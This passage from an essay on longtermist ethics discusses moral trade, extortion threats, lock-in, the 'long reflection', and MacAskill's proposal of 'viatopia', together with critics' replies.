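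A participant in the April discussion took up this criticism. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The participant preferred to think about improving the ship. He asked why humanity should steer for an island that MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it will find, rather than for waters that are very good and easy to reach.

People who want a decent future and people who want a near-best one often have reason to do the same things, such as preventing a dictatorship. Their aims conflict when the easiest way to secure a decent future rules out better ones. For example, an all-powerful world government might guarantee everyone comfort by permanently forbidding new kinds of minds and new ways of life. Someone who wanted only a good enough future might accept this, but she would need to be very sure that her standard of "good enough" had no serious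 mistakes in it.

### Trading between moral views

People who disagree about how good the future has to be may not need to settle the argument. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that both sides think make the world better. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie picking up her rubbish, without either having to persuade the other.

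The gains from compromise could be enormous in space. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a larger group that would be satisfied with common-sense utopia and a smaller one that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the larger group takes the Milky Way and the smaller one takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets nearly the best future it could hope for. A similar deal might be possible between people who would welcome very different successors and people who want a recognisably human future, an outlook Moorhouse calls "humanity forever". Supporters of that outlook might be content with their own part of space, as long as nothing morally repugnant happened in the rest.

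Trade works best when people want different things. Some groups may care about rocky planets near warm stars, or about our own solar system, while others don't mind where they live. Some may be impatient and others willing to wait. A minority that cares about artificial minds could offer the majority something in return for treating them better, and the majority might give up very little by agreeing. Advanced AIs could help by finding such deals and drawing up contracts that nobody can break.

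Compromise is harder when two groups want to use all the same resources for different purposes. Suppose that hedonists and lovers of wisdom each control 50 galaxies. If each group pursues only its own goal in its own galaxies, each scores 50 by its own measure. If they instead fill all 100 galaxies with beings who are 90% as blissful as the hedonists' ideal and 90% as wise as the wisdom lovers' ideal, each scores 90. But if combining the two goals achieves only 40% of each ideal, both score 40 and would do better apart. Combining the goals benefits both groups only if it achieves more than half of what each wants from a galaxy.

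Groups with very similar values can therefore have the least to offer each other. Two sects that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god can't build a temple that satisfies both, so either could gain more from a deal with an environmentalist.

If trade can't help much, a group's influence depends on what it owned to begin with. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic goals at the time of bargaining, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of those whose desires keep growing with their resources. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, that share would be 1%. Altruists would have that much influence only if power were widely spread, because a handful of rulers might include none. A majority could also vote to ban whatever a minority values most, even if the majority cared little about the matter.

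The timing of a deal matters too. People who are still short of ordinary comforts may give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a good life on Earth. Once they are rich, they may want galaxies for themselves and no longer find the same deal attractive.

### Threats

People who can bargain can also extort. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he hands over his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he can no longer use those resources for anything he values. Either way, the world is worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed.

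Even rare threats could undo the gains from trade if people carried them out. Suppose people spend 5% of the universe's resources on carrying out threats and the other 95% on good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the total is 95 − 5 = 90, which is still excellent. If each unit of bad counts 20 times as much as a unit of good, the total is 95 − 100 = −5, and extinction would have been better. On a view that counts good and bad separately, far fewer carried-out threats could lead to a similar conclusion.

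People with good values may be at a disadvantage when threats are possible because they are less willing to make them. They might lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat. A law against extortion would help if everyone accepted it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept it or that it would last. They conclude that preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice. Without threats, compromise could make the future mostly great on most of the views they consider, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

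MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade and agreement raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgements, but they imply that most of the value he expects depends on people being able to make and keep deals.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

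A deal that nobody can break is a problem if the people who made it were wrong. Lock-in happens when an early decision or event fixes values or institutions so firmly that later generations can't change them. A dictator with AI police could cause lock-in, and so could a well-meaning treaty.

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the first wave of space settlers may claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever be able to reach. If the rule is first come, first served, a few of the quickest and greediest may own almost everything. Dividing the stars equally among everyone then alive seems fairer, but it would give many of them to people who had no use for them or who would use them to do harm. If territory in space is easier to defend than to seize, later generations could not easily take back what the first owners misused.

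A safer treaty might have an end date. MacAskill includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among his proposals for keeping options open. Countries could agree, for example, that nobody may claim another star system for 50 years, after which the ban would lapse unless they renewed it. But people who give up something permanent, such as a weapon or a head start, will usually want something permanent in return.

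### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which people might improve their own minds to help them think (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists other suggested lengths, from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years in an interview with MacAskill.

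The argument for a long reflection resembles the argument for waiting to find out whether AIs are conscious, since even centuries of delay may do little harm compared with an irreversible mistake. The reflection would also give enhanced humans, AIs and people who had refused enhancement time to compare their conclusions.

Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices by people who influence one another can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the period of discussion required broad agreement, a small group could block it forever, causing the lock-in that the plan was meant to avoid.

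*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the further difficulty that safety often conflicts with keeping options open. A world government might reduce the risk of war but make some political futures impossible. If so, humanity can't make itself safe first and reflect afterward, because it would have to make some of the most important decisions before reflecting on them.

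The people doing the reflecting might not be good enough at it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so they need to spend a long time fixing their flaws before they build powerful AIs. On this view, even a thousand years of reflection would help only if people used the time to become better thinkers.

### Viatopia

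*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, January 2026) proposes a more general aim, "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. Another is Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its ideal on the others.

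MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, although past utopias have usually horrified later generations. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach is usually sensible but gives too little guidance if AI brings many huge problems at once. For instance, people couldn't use it to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

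He suggests that a viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, including wealth, knowledge, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. The reflection need not take long if AIs can do a lot of thinking quickly.

In a note, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would therefore qualify, while one certain to become a common-sense utopia worth 40% as much as the best feasible future would not. People who want a good enough future would choose the second society, and many of them would deny that the first was in a good position. For moral views on which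 value can't be quantified, he instead requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

In a reply to the essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The analogy of the lost travellers suggests an answer, since it is often easier to recognise high ground than to know the way home. But this applies only to conditions that are useful whatever future people want. Stability, for example, does not qualify, because it is useful only if what it preserves is worth preserving. Mathers also noted that the essay did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill's earlier series treats it as a priority, and by his reasoning about trade it should be near the top of the list.

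The AI researcher Wei Dai doubted that better arguments would win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better and most lack the ability or the training to reflect well. He thought a solution might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. He added that people often adopt moral views to gain status but lose status by admitting it, so public debate tends to ignore the problem. This is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on deliberation, but less so for the parts of viatopia that only keep options open, since people can agree to leave a question open without agreeing on how to answer it.

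Another reader, Simon, suggested that competitive markets might be enough if governments broke up monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord answered that economists' theorems show only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world with one delighted person and eight billion miserable ones could meet that condition. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution. Moral trade has a similar limit, since it can improve on whatever division of power people start with but can't make an unfair division fair.

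Tristan Katz objected to offering a positive vision without saying clearly that people should delay such a dangerous transition until they can make it safe. But delay is compatible with viatopia, since slowing down is one way to keep options open.

Common-sense utopia could itself be a viatopia. Its inhabitants would be safe, free and rich, with every opportunity to ask what they were overlooking. If they left most of the galaxies unclaimed and kept debating how to treat artificial minds, they could later correct many of their mistakes. Dividing up the stars forever and fixing the rights of artificial minds in an unamendable constitution might leave them just as happy, but it would make any mistakes permanent.
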